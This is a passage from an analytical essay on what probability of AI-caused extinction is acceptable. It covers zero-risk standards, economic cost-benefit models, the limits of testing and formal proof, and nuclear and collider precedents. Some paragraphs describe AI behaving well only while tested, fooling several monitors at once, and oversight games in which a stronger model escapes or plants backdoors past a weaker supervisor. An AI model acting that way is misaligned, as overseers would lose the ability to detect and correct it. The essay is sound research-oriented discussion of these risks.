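Another reply is to narrow the standard to avoidable risks that a few people impose on everyone else. Kent similarly denies that natural dangers justify "wilfully inflicting avoidable risks on third parties". The narrower standard would permit driving, since almost everyone takes part, and would not blame anybody for asteroids, but it would still apply to AI companies.

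A standard of zero acceptable extinction risk would also apply to particle physicists, since a collider is avoidable, a small group decides to run it, and everyone would die if it destroyed the Earth. Even a risk of one in a trillion would rule it out. Kent doesn't demand zero risk. He thinks further theoretical work and careful early experiments could make limits much stricter than one in a million workable, and accepts that this might delay or prevent some research. He would reconsider a strict policy if it proved impossible to apply consistently.

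The halt itself is an even harder case. A few powerful governments would impose it, and they could avoid its risks by choosing not to. If they threatened to destroy a secret data center in a country with nuclear weapons, they would impose a risk of war on billions of people who had no say. Campaigners can reply that a government that merely refuses to license AI imposes no risk on anyone. That reply works for a ban that everyone obeys, but not for one that must be enforced by threats.

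### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

Campaigners can also argue that whoever wants to build something dangerous has to show that it is safe. Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. If they fail, they cannot proceed, and nobody has to prove that a halt is free of risk.

Even a very small risk is above zero, however, and Häggström sees little reason to worry about a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance that an AI model ends civilization. Requiring proof that the risk is exactly zero would amount to a permanent ban, like the one Stop AI calls for. Such a ban would be consistent only because it leaves out the risks of halting AI development.

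The risks of not using AI could be large. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and only an advanced AI system could steer it away in time. If the developer had to prove the system perfectly safe before using it, people would have to hope that the asteroid missed. The burden of proof therefore has to depend partly on the danger of doing nothing.

Sandin and colleagues recommend applying the precautionary principle to precautionary measures as well. This is sensible if both sides only have to meet a reasonable standard of evidence. But if both have to prove zero risk, the original objection still applies, because nobody can prove that a halt is harmless either. According to *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, Martin Peterson, one of Sandin's coauthors, later argued that the principle can't coherently select one action over another,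 though it may still guide beliefs.

It also matters who judges the evidence. The physicists who reviewed the Brookhaven collider at first said that even an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew this judgment after Kent criticized it, though they still considered the theoretical arguments for safety compelling. As Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original report. He recommends that people agree on an acceptable level of risk well before anyone proposes an experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment take part in the debate.

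### Fates worse than extinction

The LessWrong author also permits a risk of extinction if the alternative is worse than extinction. The post's example is a fear, common in American AI companies, that China will use AI to take over the world and create a tyranny like the one in George Orwell's *1984*. Someone who shares this fear might accept a risk of extinction to stay ahead of China.

The author requires the worse fate, tyranny, to be "sufficiently likely", which implies that people may ignore a small enough chance of it. It would be strange to ignore small chances of tyranny but never of extinction, which is supposed to be less bad. But if people could not ignore any chance of tyranny either, a one-in-a-billion chance of it could justify almost any risk of extinction. The only sensible approach is to weigh the two risks against each other, which means giving up zero tolerance for extinction.

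Both sides in a race could also claim the exception. Chinese developers could say they had to build AI first to prevent American domination, and the competition would make both sides less careful. Bostrom warns that a system strong enough to enforce a halt worldwide might itself become totalitarian. The exception therefore depends on whether building AI makes permanent tyranny less likely overall, which is at least as hard to estimate as how building AI affects the risk of extinction.

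### Which replies keep "zero"

| Reply | Does it permit a halt? | What happens to "zero" |
|---|---|---|
| Count only added risk | Yes, if a halt is the safer option | It survives as "do not raise the total", which allows AI that carries some risk |
| Count only credible mechanisms | Not by itself, since a halt has credible dangers | It survives for credible risks only |
| Ignore risks far below the natural background | Only if the risks of halting are that small | A small positive number replaces it |
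| Forbid only avoidable risks that a few impose on all | Doubtful if governments have to enforce the halt by threats | It survives for a narrower class of actions |
| Put the burden of proof on the developer | Yes | It survives only as a permanent ban; otherwise a small positive number replaces it |

A proponent's best answer combines several of these replies into one rule. Nobody may raise the total risk of extinction by any credible mechanism, and developers have to show that their systems would not. This rule keeps zero as a meaningful limit without forbidding every option. It also commits the proponent to accepting advanced AI if good evidence shows it would make extinction less likely, and to opposing a halt that would make extinction more likely.

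## How much risk cost-benefit models would allow

A rule against raising the total risk of extinction gives weight only to survival. Cost-benefit models weigh gains such as wealth and longer lives against the risk. They are the main rival to zero tolerance because they almost always produce an acceptable probability above zero. Depending on the assumptions, that probability ranges from almost 100% to less than one in 100 million.

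### The acceptance formula

Economists use "utility" for how good a life is for the person living it. Suppose extinction has a utility of zero, life today has a utility of U, and life after AI succeeds has a utility of V. A gamble with a probability d of extinction is worth taking if:

(1 − d) × V ≥ U, or equivalently d ≤ 1 − U/V

Any improvement therefore justifies some risk. If success doubled utility, the limit would be 50%.

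*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) estimates U from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times the average American's annual consumption. This gives life today a utility of 6, in units where a 1% rise in consumption adds about 0.01.

The value of a tenfold rise in consumption depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, known as logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Utility is then 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. A tenfold rise in consumption raises utility from 6 to 8.3, so the limit is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%. At a coefficient of 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice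 as rich, and utility is 7 − 1/c. A tenfold rise then raises utility from 6 to 6.9, so the limit is about 13%.

| Consumption rises | Limit with logarithmic utility | Limit with a coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 7.7% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14.2% |
| A million times | 70% | 14.3% |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so a large enough increase could justify almost any risk. With a coefficient of 2, utility can never exceed 7, and the first doubling of consumption provides half of the possible gain. Since current utility is 6, no increase in consumption can justify a risk above 1 − 6/7, or about 14%.

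These numbers make extinction only about three to seven times as bad as a tenfold rise in wealth is good, in the terms of the argument from value. Many people would find that ratio absurdly low, and someone defending a much stricter limit can start by rejecting it.

### Jones's limits

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Jones applies this reasoning to a choice between two futures. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. With AI, everyone may die at once, but if they survive, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. He also considers an AI that halves death rates, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

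| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At a coefficient of exactly 1, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing. At a coefficient of 2, infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, about half the 14% in the worked example. That example compared AI with a world that stays as it is, but in Jones's model people would also become rich without AI, only more slowly.

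Longer lives raise the limits so much because extra years, unlike extra money, don't become less valuable as a person gets more of them. In this model, a second century of life is worth as much as the first, apart from the discount for having to wait for it.

The size of the risk also matters greatly. In a simpler version of the model, people choose how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. If that chance is 1% and people value their lives at six times their consumption, a year's risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain. With logarithmic utility, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a total risk of about one in three. If the yearly chance is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and they should never start. With a risk-aversion coefficient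 of 2 and a yearly chance of 1%, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%, because their lives become more valuable as they get richer.

Jones says he is not trying to settle whether to shut AI down, but a campaigner could use his model to argue for a halt without claiming that the acceptable risk is zero. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the latest survey. Both figures are at or above his limits for wealth alone at coefficients of 2 and 3, except that 5% is below the limit for infinite consumption at a coefficient of 2. An opponent would reply that AI will also extend lives.

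### Why another model is far stricter

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (current version April 2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask what risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept. Their preferred case assumes a coefficient of 1.5, an AI that raises growth to 30% a year, and a discount rate of 3%, which means a benefit counts for about 3% less for each year it is delayed. In this case, the planner would accept an immediate risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but this is a slip, since their table and discussion both give the higher figure.) The limit falls to about one in 87,000 with a coefficient of 2 and rises to 45% with logarithmic utility.

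Most of the gap between the two papers comes from how they value life. Jones adjusts his formula for each coefficient so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead fix a level of consumption at which life has no value, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at a coefficient of 1.5 ($17 million for an average American) and about 47,000 years at a coefficient of 2 (nearly $2 billion). With Jones's value of six years, their formula would give limits of about 16% at a coefficient of 1.5 and 8% at a coefficient of 2.

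They do mention that individuals may reasonably accept a greater risk of death than humanity should accept for itself, because other people can have children to replace those who die, but nobody could do so after extinction. This is a good reason to value humanity's survival above the sum of the lives at stake. But it would have to justify multiplying Jones's figure by about 70 in one case and by nearly 8,000 in the other.

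### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom considers only people alive today and reaches a limit of 97% on the acceptable risk of extinction. He likens AI development to risky surgery rather than Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die anyway, like a patient with untreated heart disease.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a risk x increases their life expectancy if:

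(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

A rule based on average life expectancy treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of the population. Bostrom notes that his probability could stand for the expected share of people who die. Hardly anyone would approve of killing 7.8 billion people so the rest could live for 1,400 years, so the calculation can't by itself show that a 97% risk is acceptable. Jones has a similar problem because he treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of a tenth of the population. He concedes that people who think extinction is worse would want lower limits.

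In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström called the conclusions of Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another critic expected people to quote the calculation in support of faster AI development even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse a view that counts only existing people, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He had planned to add an analysis based on minimizing existential risk, but left it for future work because the paper was already long.

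### What waiting costs

A limit of 97% or 29% applies only if the choice is between developing AI now and never developing it. A patient who would accept a 29% chance of dying in surgery should still wait a month if a better surgeon could then operate with a 5% risk. Jones likewise notes that it may be best to delay AI until further delay would no longer make it safer. In *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), Houlden extended Jones's model to include a pause. He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is best in some cases.

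Bostrom's second model covers this choice. Let m be people's yearly death rate now, n their death rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk from AI. People should launch when the risk falls to:

(m − n) / (m + r)

If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, this comes to about 19%, and people who start with a 50% risk should wait about nine years.

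Bostrom gets his death rate of 2.5% a year by spreading deaths evenly over the average 40 years of remaining life. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the formula gives a limit of about 6% for a launch today. The limit would rise as the people now alive grew older, but the 2.5% rate is about three times too high for the first years of waiting.

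He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. Most pause campaigners want nearly the opposite, which is to stop before anyone builds such a system.

The same approach can also justify enormous spending to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner with logarithmic utility would tolerate a 45% risk if there were no other way to get AI's benefits, but would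 give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to remove a 10% risk.

### Benefits lost and benefits postponed

The harm from delaying AI depends on how much future generations count. A woman who dies of cancer a year before AI finds a cure never benefits from it, while someone born 50 years later gets the cure whether or not AI is delayed by a year. If humanity's future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses about a billionth of its value, so it is worth waiting a year to cut the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion (ignoring other threats that AI might have prevented in the meantime). Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk.

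Jones finds that if AI brings only wealth, a lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight, reduces the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves death rates, the limit at the lower discount rate rises to 91%.

This last result depends on the assumption that death rates would never fall without AI. Suppose humanity will last 10,000 years, the same number of people are born each year, and doubling their lifespans doubles the value of each year. If only AI can double lifespans, a planner who values all years equally should accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans after 100 years, the limit falls to 0.5%, because AI would improve only the first century.

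The effect of a lower discount rate also depends on the form of utility. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, cutting the rate from 3% to 0.2% lowers the limit from one in 87,000 to one in 490,000 at a coefficient of 2, but raises it from 45% to 88% with logarithmic utility. At a coefficient of 2, utility has a ceiling that ordinary growth eventually brings people close to, whereas logarithmic utility has none, so people with AI get further ahead forever. Counting future generations therefore supports a strict limit only if AI's benefits are mostly things that people would eventually get anyway.

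### Who takes the risk and who gains

Poor people have more to gain from AI. At a coefficient of 2, a person who consumes half the average should accept a risk of up to 26% for a tenfold rise in consumption, compared with 6.5% for a person who consumes twice the average. Under Bostrom's timing formula, older people should likewise accept more risk than younger people. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, someone with about five years left to live should want a launch at a risk of 65%, while someone with 75 years left should wait until the risk falls to 11%.

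Many people think a fair policy should give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom argues that doing so favors an earlier launch, because the poor and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait. This assumes that AI's benefits would reach them. If a tenfold rise in consumption went to only one person in ten, average utility at a coefficient of 2 would rise from 6 to 6.09, and the limit for society would fall from 13% to 1.5%.

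For the other nine people, nothing would improve, so V would equal U and the limit would be 1 − 6/6, or zero. A herder who would never benefit from AI could therefore reject every risk from it out of self-interest, without any principle about extinction. If everyone had to come out ahead, one such person would make the limit zero for the whole world. Defenders of AI could avoid this by sharing the gains, since even a small benefit to the herder would raise his limit above zero.

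A planner who adds up everyone's utility ignores such objections, and nobody in these models has to consent to the risk. The real decision-makers may be even less cautious. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide, and they think these people's careers suggest they are unusually willing to accept existential risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish actors who care about their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

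### Whether a standard model can give exactly zero

The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would accept a tiny risk, although some of the paper's results look like zero tolerance. At a coefficient of 2, one table gives the verdict "no TAI" (no transformative AI) in every case where AI might turn dangerous after 50 years. This is because Growiec and Prettner also assume an immediate risk of 0.003%, which is already more than the planner would accept in total.

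In another of their scenarios, the danger grows as people become richer, and they say the planner should "never" build AI. Strictly, their calculation allows a danger that grows too slowly for their software to register. Extinction is also eventually certain in this scenario, so we can learn little from it about a small one-off risk.

If the future is infinite, the size of the risk stops making a difference, as in the argument that ruin is infinitely bad. The acceptance formula then can't rank the two options, so it doesn't clearly imply that the acceptable risk is zero either. Growiec and Prettner mark such cases "not defined".

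Jones's model comes closest to allowing no risk at all. If AI does not reduce death rates, the highest acceptable risk shrinks toward zero as the discount rate does, even when AI offers infinite consumption. At a coefficient of 2, making everyone infinitely rich today, rather than letting their consumption grow at 2% a year, is worth about seven extra years of the best possible life for everyone. Because that gain is finite, it cannot make up for any fixed chance of losing an endless future.

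But if the future is long but finite, the risk limit is about seven divided by the future's length in years. That is about one in 140,000 for a future of a million years, and about one in 140 million for a billion years. To justify a limit of exactly zero, a campaigner would have to show that humanity can last forever, that every later century counts as much as this one, and that without AI, people would eventually get everything of lasting value it offers.

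## Whether anyone could show that the risk is zero

If zero is the right limit, someone still has to show that a particular AI system meets it. In its press release calling for a permanent ban, Stop AI argued that no experiment could show that a system smarter than all of humanity "will stay safe forever". That is true, and no mathematical proof could show it either. But nobody can show that a bridge or a vaccine will stay safe forever, so the argument isn't specific to AI. It is more useful to ask how low a risk evidence could ever establish, because that determines whether anyone could show that AI meets even a near-zero standard.

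### What testing can show

Suppose a system has the same unknown chance p of failing each time someone uses it, and it passes n independent tests in a row. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Engineers commonly rule out any failure rate that would make this chance lower than 5%. The highest rate that remains, called the 95% upper limit, is the one at which (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. When n is large, this is roughly:

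p ≈ 3/n

Tests without a failure can lower the upper limit on the risk, but no number of them can bring it to zero. At 95% confidence, 300 such tests put the limit at about 1%. A limit of one in a million takes three million tests, and one in a billion takes three billion.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The evidence for this is weak, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million miles.

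The calculation also assumes that future conditions will be like the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A capable AI might also recognize a test and behave well only until it is over, in which case more tests of the same kind would not expose it.

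Nobody can safely run even one full test of whether an AI system would cause human extinction, because no testers would survive a failure. Developers have to test weaker systems, or put strong ones in artificial situations, and then assume that the results apply to strong systems in real situations.

Engineers can demonstrate a lower maximum risk by combining safeguards. If two devices each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million. About 3,000 tests of each device without a failure would then replace three million tests of the pair. Independence is hard to establish for AI because a system clever enough to fool one monitor may fool the other in the same way.

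Theory can help too. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but that a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They think advanced AI needs a similar theoretical basis.

### What a proof can show

A proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without checking every pair. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AGI, because even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible. They want each program to come with a proof that it meets its safety requirements, and chips that run only programs with such proofs. A proof may be very hard to find but is easy to check, so people could rely on one even if it came from an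 AI they distrusted.

The first difficulty is stating exactly what to prove. Engineers can easily write a formal requirement that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, but "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder to formalize, and Tegmark and Omohundro set that problem aside to start with easier ones. A system can also meet a formal requirement and still be unsafe. They mention that for 15 years, the code that protected American nuclear missiles from unauthorized launch was 00000000. An engineer could have proved that the lock opened only for the correct code, even though that code was easy to guess.

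Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, divide the task into three parts. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier checks that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

The world model might be wrong, though, and the chance of this grows with time. Suppose the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step. An AI that is provably safe in the model for n steps will then be safe in reality with a probability of at least:

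(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

If ε is one in a million and the AI takes one step per second, the proof guarantees about a 92% chance that the AI stays safe for a day and a 55% chance that it stays safe for a week. The AI may be much safer than that, but the proof does not show it. A permanent guarantee would need a model whose chance of error is zero or shrinks fast enough over time, and a shrinking chance would still leave some risk.

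Dalrymple and colleagues count a proof that the probability of harm is below a stated limit as a guarantee, so they do not require zero risk. PauseAI's demand for "provably safe AI" could also permit some risk if the group uses the phrase in this technical sense.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Software engineers call this use of proof formal verification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that it will give strong protection against major AI threats in the near term. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to guarantee that its landing software had no internal flaws of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about whether a faulty transistor could stop the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed. By one analysis, software accounts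 for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would only reduce a 50% chance of failure to about 40%.

Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on an entire human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

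A commenter on Dickson's post called this unfair, because the advocates had proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That seems much more achievable, but a synthesizer that cannot make any pathogen on a list might still make a new one, and the guarantee would not cover other routes to extinction.

Dickson also says that advocates hope to "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%". Martinez Suñé replied in another comment that the approach does not rely on a zero failure rate, because the specification can include probabilities of harm. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's coauthors, makes the same point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Engineers can sometimes prove, for instance, that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating.

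Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model of the world and not the world, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might include only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, not a prediction of its value. An elevator designer similarly needs to know the greatest load the elevator will carry, not the weight of each passenger. Ammann would also monitor the AI in use and switch to a safer backup whenever events didn't match the model.

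This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can simulate a whole human body. It is less convincing for extinction, where the model has to cover every way a superintelligence might kill everyone, including ways nobody has imagined. The more possibilities the model covers, the harder it is to prove that any useful action is safe. A backup helps only if people notice the problem in time to switch to it.

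Others doubt that complete guarantees are possible even in principle. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues from results in logic and computing that complete control of AI is unattainable. Haider defines complete control as full predictability plus total adherence to safety requirements, but safety doesn't always require full predictability. For example, a casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it can be sure the ball won't land on 45, because the wheel's numbers only go up to 36.

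Recent work has concentrated on areas where requirements are easier to state. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, funds a program called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple formerly led. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the program's director said it had abandoned the selection process for one of its technical areas. The program would also widen another area, which had focused narrowly on controlling physical systems, into a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. In an update on the program, ARIA said it expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Its current call for proposals runs quarterly, and it expects to fund a small number of projects.

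Better cybersecurity could make AI safer, for example by making powerful models harder to steal. But success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that anyone can prove a superintelligence won't cause extinction, because "no access without a password" is much easier to define than "no harm to humanity".

### When the safety argument is wrong

Any argument that a system is safe may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that this matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, the probability of catastrophe is:

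P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report's risk estimate applies only if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The possible flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. That is 100 times the reported risk, so in this example nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the report is mistaken.

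The table gives other cases. For illustration only, its last row uses the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers as the risk from an AI whose safety argument has failed.

| Risk the report claims | Chance that its argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 | About one in ten million |
| One in a billion | One in 1,000 | One in 1,000 | About one in a million |
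| Zero | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 | About one in ten million |
| Zero | One in 1,000 | 5% | About one in 20,000 |

Even a proof that extinction is impossible would leave some risk, because the proof could be flawed. If the chance of extinction would be 5% given a flaw, a developer claiming a total risk below one in a million would need the chance of a flaw to be below one in 50,000.

Very few arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers in a large medical database would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Most retractions result from honest errors, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Most were rounding or copying errors, which would not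 always change a conclusion.

A second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the 5% case, the total risk falls from one in 20,000 to one in 20 million. But two arguments that rest on the same mistaken theory are not independent, and people often discover a shared assumption only after it turns out to be false.

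Ord and colleagues say their reasoning would not forbid dropping a pencil, because not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world. That reply doesn't apply to building superintelligence, because people have described in some detail how it could kill everyone.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists have twice had to judge in advance whether an experiment might kill everyone. The first was the Trinity test, the first explosion of a nuclear bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945. Some feared that its heat would start a runaway nuclear reaction in the air. According to The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, Enrico Fermi, one of the physicists behind the bomb, offered colleagues a bet on whether the reaction would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Hans Bethe, another of the bomb's physicists, had already calculated that such a reaction was almost certainly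 impossible.

In 1946, a year after the first atomic bomb test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a report at the Los Alamos laboratory on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They found that burning air should lose energy faster than the nuclear reactions could supply it. They gave a margin of safety rather than a probability, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

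The usual figure comes from the physicist Arthur Compton. In the common version of the story, he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports odds of slightly less than one in three million, from an interview Compton gave to the writer Pearl Buck in 1959. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives a figure of three in 100,000. The highest of these numbers for the same event is 90 times the lowest. If writers can introduce an error that large by retelling a story, the figure is poor evidence of what anyone calculated in 1945.

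The physicists were right about Trinity, but a later test showed how they could have been wrong. In March 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of four to eight megatons. The actual yield was 15, and fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers, who also worked at Los Alamos, understood the relevant theory but had ignored reactions involving one form of lithium that supplied most of the energy. A similar oversight could have invalidated the calculation about the atmosphere.

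Suppose the physicists in 1945 were 99% sure of their argument, and thought there was a one-in-10,000 chance of igniting the atmosphere if it was wrong. The total risk would then have been about one in a million, even if their calculation gave zero. Compton's figure of three in a million, whatever its origin, is therefore not absurdly high for people who allowed for the chance that they were wrong. A strict zero standard would have forbidden the test at either level of risk.

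### Particle colliders

The other occasion was the construction of powerful particle colliders. In a 1999 paper that formed a key part of the safety case for the Brookhaven collider, physicists put the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet below two in a billion per year of operation. They based this on the natural collisions that cosmic rays cause.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, or 1.5 million times the claimed yearly risk. Most errors would be harmless, but nobody could be confident that all of them would be. Adrian Kent, who had criticized the Brookhaven reviewers for accepting too small a margin of safety, also found mistakes in how different versions of the paper stated its probabilities. These may have been only typing errors.

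A deeper flaw in the argument was that it used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that only survivors can study their past. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, at no more than one in a trillion per year. The original conclusion held up, but experts looking for ways the experiment might end the world had missed the flaw.

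Safety reviewers did better with the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where the main fear was that it would create a black hole. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. First, several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that got trapped in the Earth without destroying it. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, those that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe.

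Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but published no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke of odds below one in 10<sup>40</sup>. That figure holds only if his physics is right. If there were a one-in-a-trillion chance that the argument was wrong, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster if it was, the total risk would be one in 10<sup>24</sup>, or 10<sup>16</sup> times higher.

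Ord and colleagues wanted more work before the collider started. They imagined a society that would accept a risk amounting to an expected 1,000 deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The collider's years of safe operation since then do not refute them, because even a risk 1,000 times their limit would very probably have left us alive.

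AI developers are in a worse position than the physicists. The physicists had well-tested theories and billions of years of natural collisions to check them against, and experts still missed a flaw. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

### The Compton constant

Tegmark wants AI companies to make a calculation like Compton's before they release a superintelligence. He and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology define the "Compton constant" as the probability that such a system escapes human control. He told The Guardian that companies should have to calculate a percentage because "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He said he had calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

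The students' work suggests how such a calculation might go. Engels and colleagues had language models play games in which one model, the Guard, tries to supervise another, the Houdini, which tries to get past it. They scored the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the stronger of two players 400 points apart should win about ten games in 11. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability.

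| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the killer hidden among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These figures already assume the best use of intermediate supervisors. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time.

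Tegmark's 90% is close to the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames, but the main text of the paper contains no such estimate for a real superintelligence. Engels and colleagues say their method would have to be applied to more realistic settings to estimate the Compton constant. They told the models to play their roles, measured general ability by people's votes on chatbot answers, and extended straight-line trends beyond the models they had tested. In Wargames, a third language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. The multiplication also assumes that a failure at one step doesn't affect the next. Even an accurate constant would measure the probability of losing control of AI rather than the probability of extinction.

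The possibility of error lowers a high estimate, just as it raises a tiny one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the games are uninformative about real superintelligence, and that someone who ignored them would put the risk at 10%. The combined estimate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%, or 50%, which would still fail any standard like Compton's.

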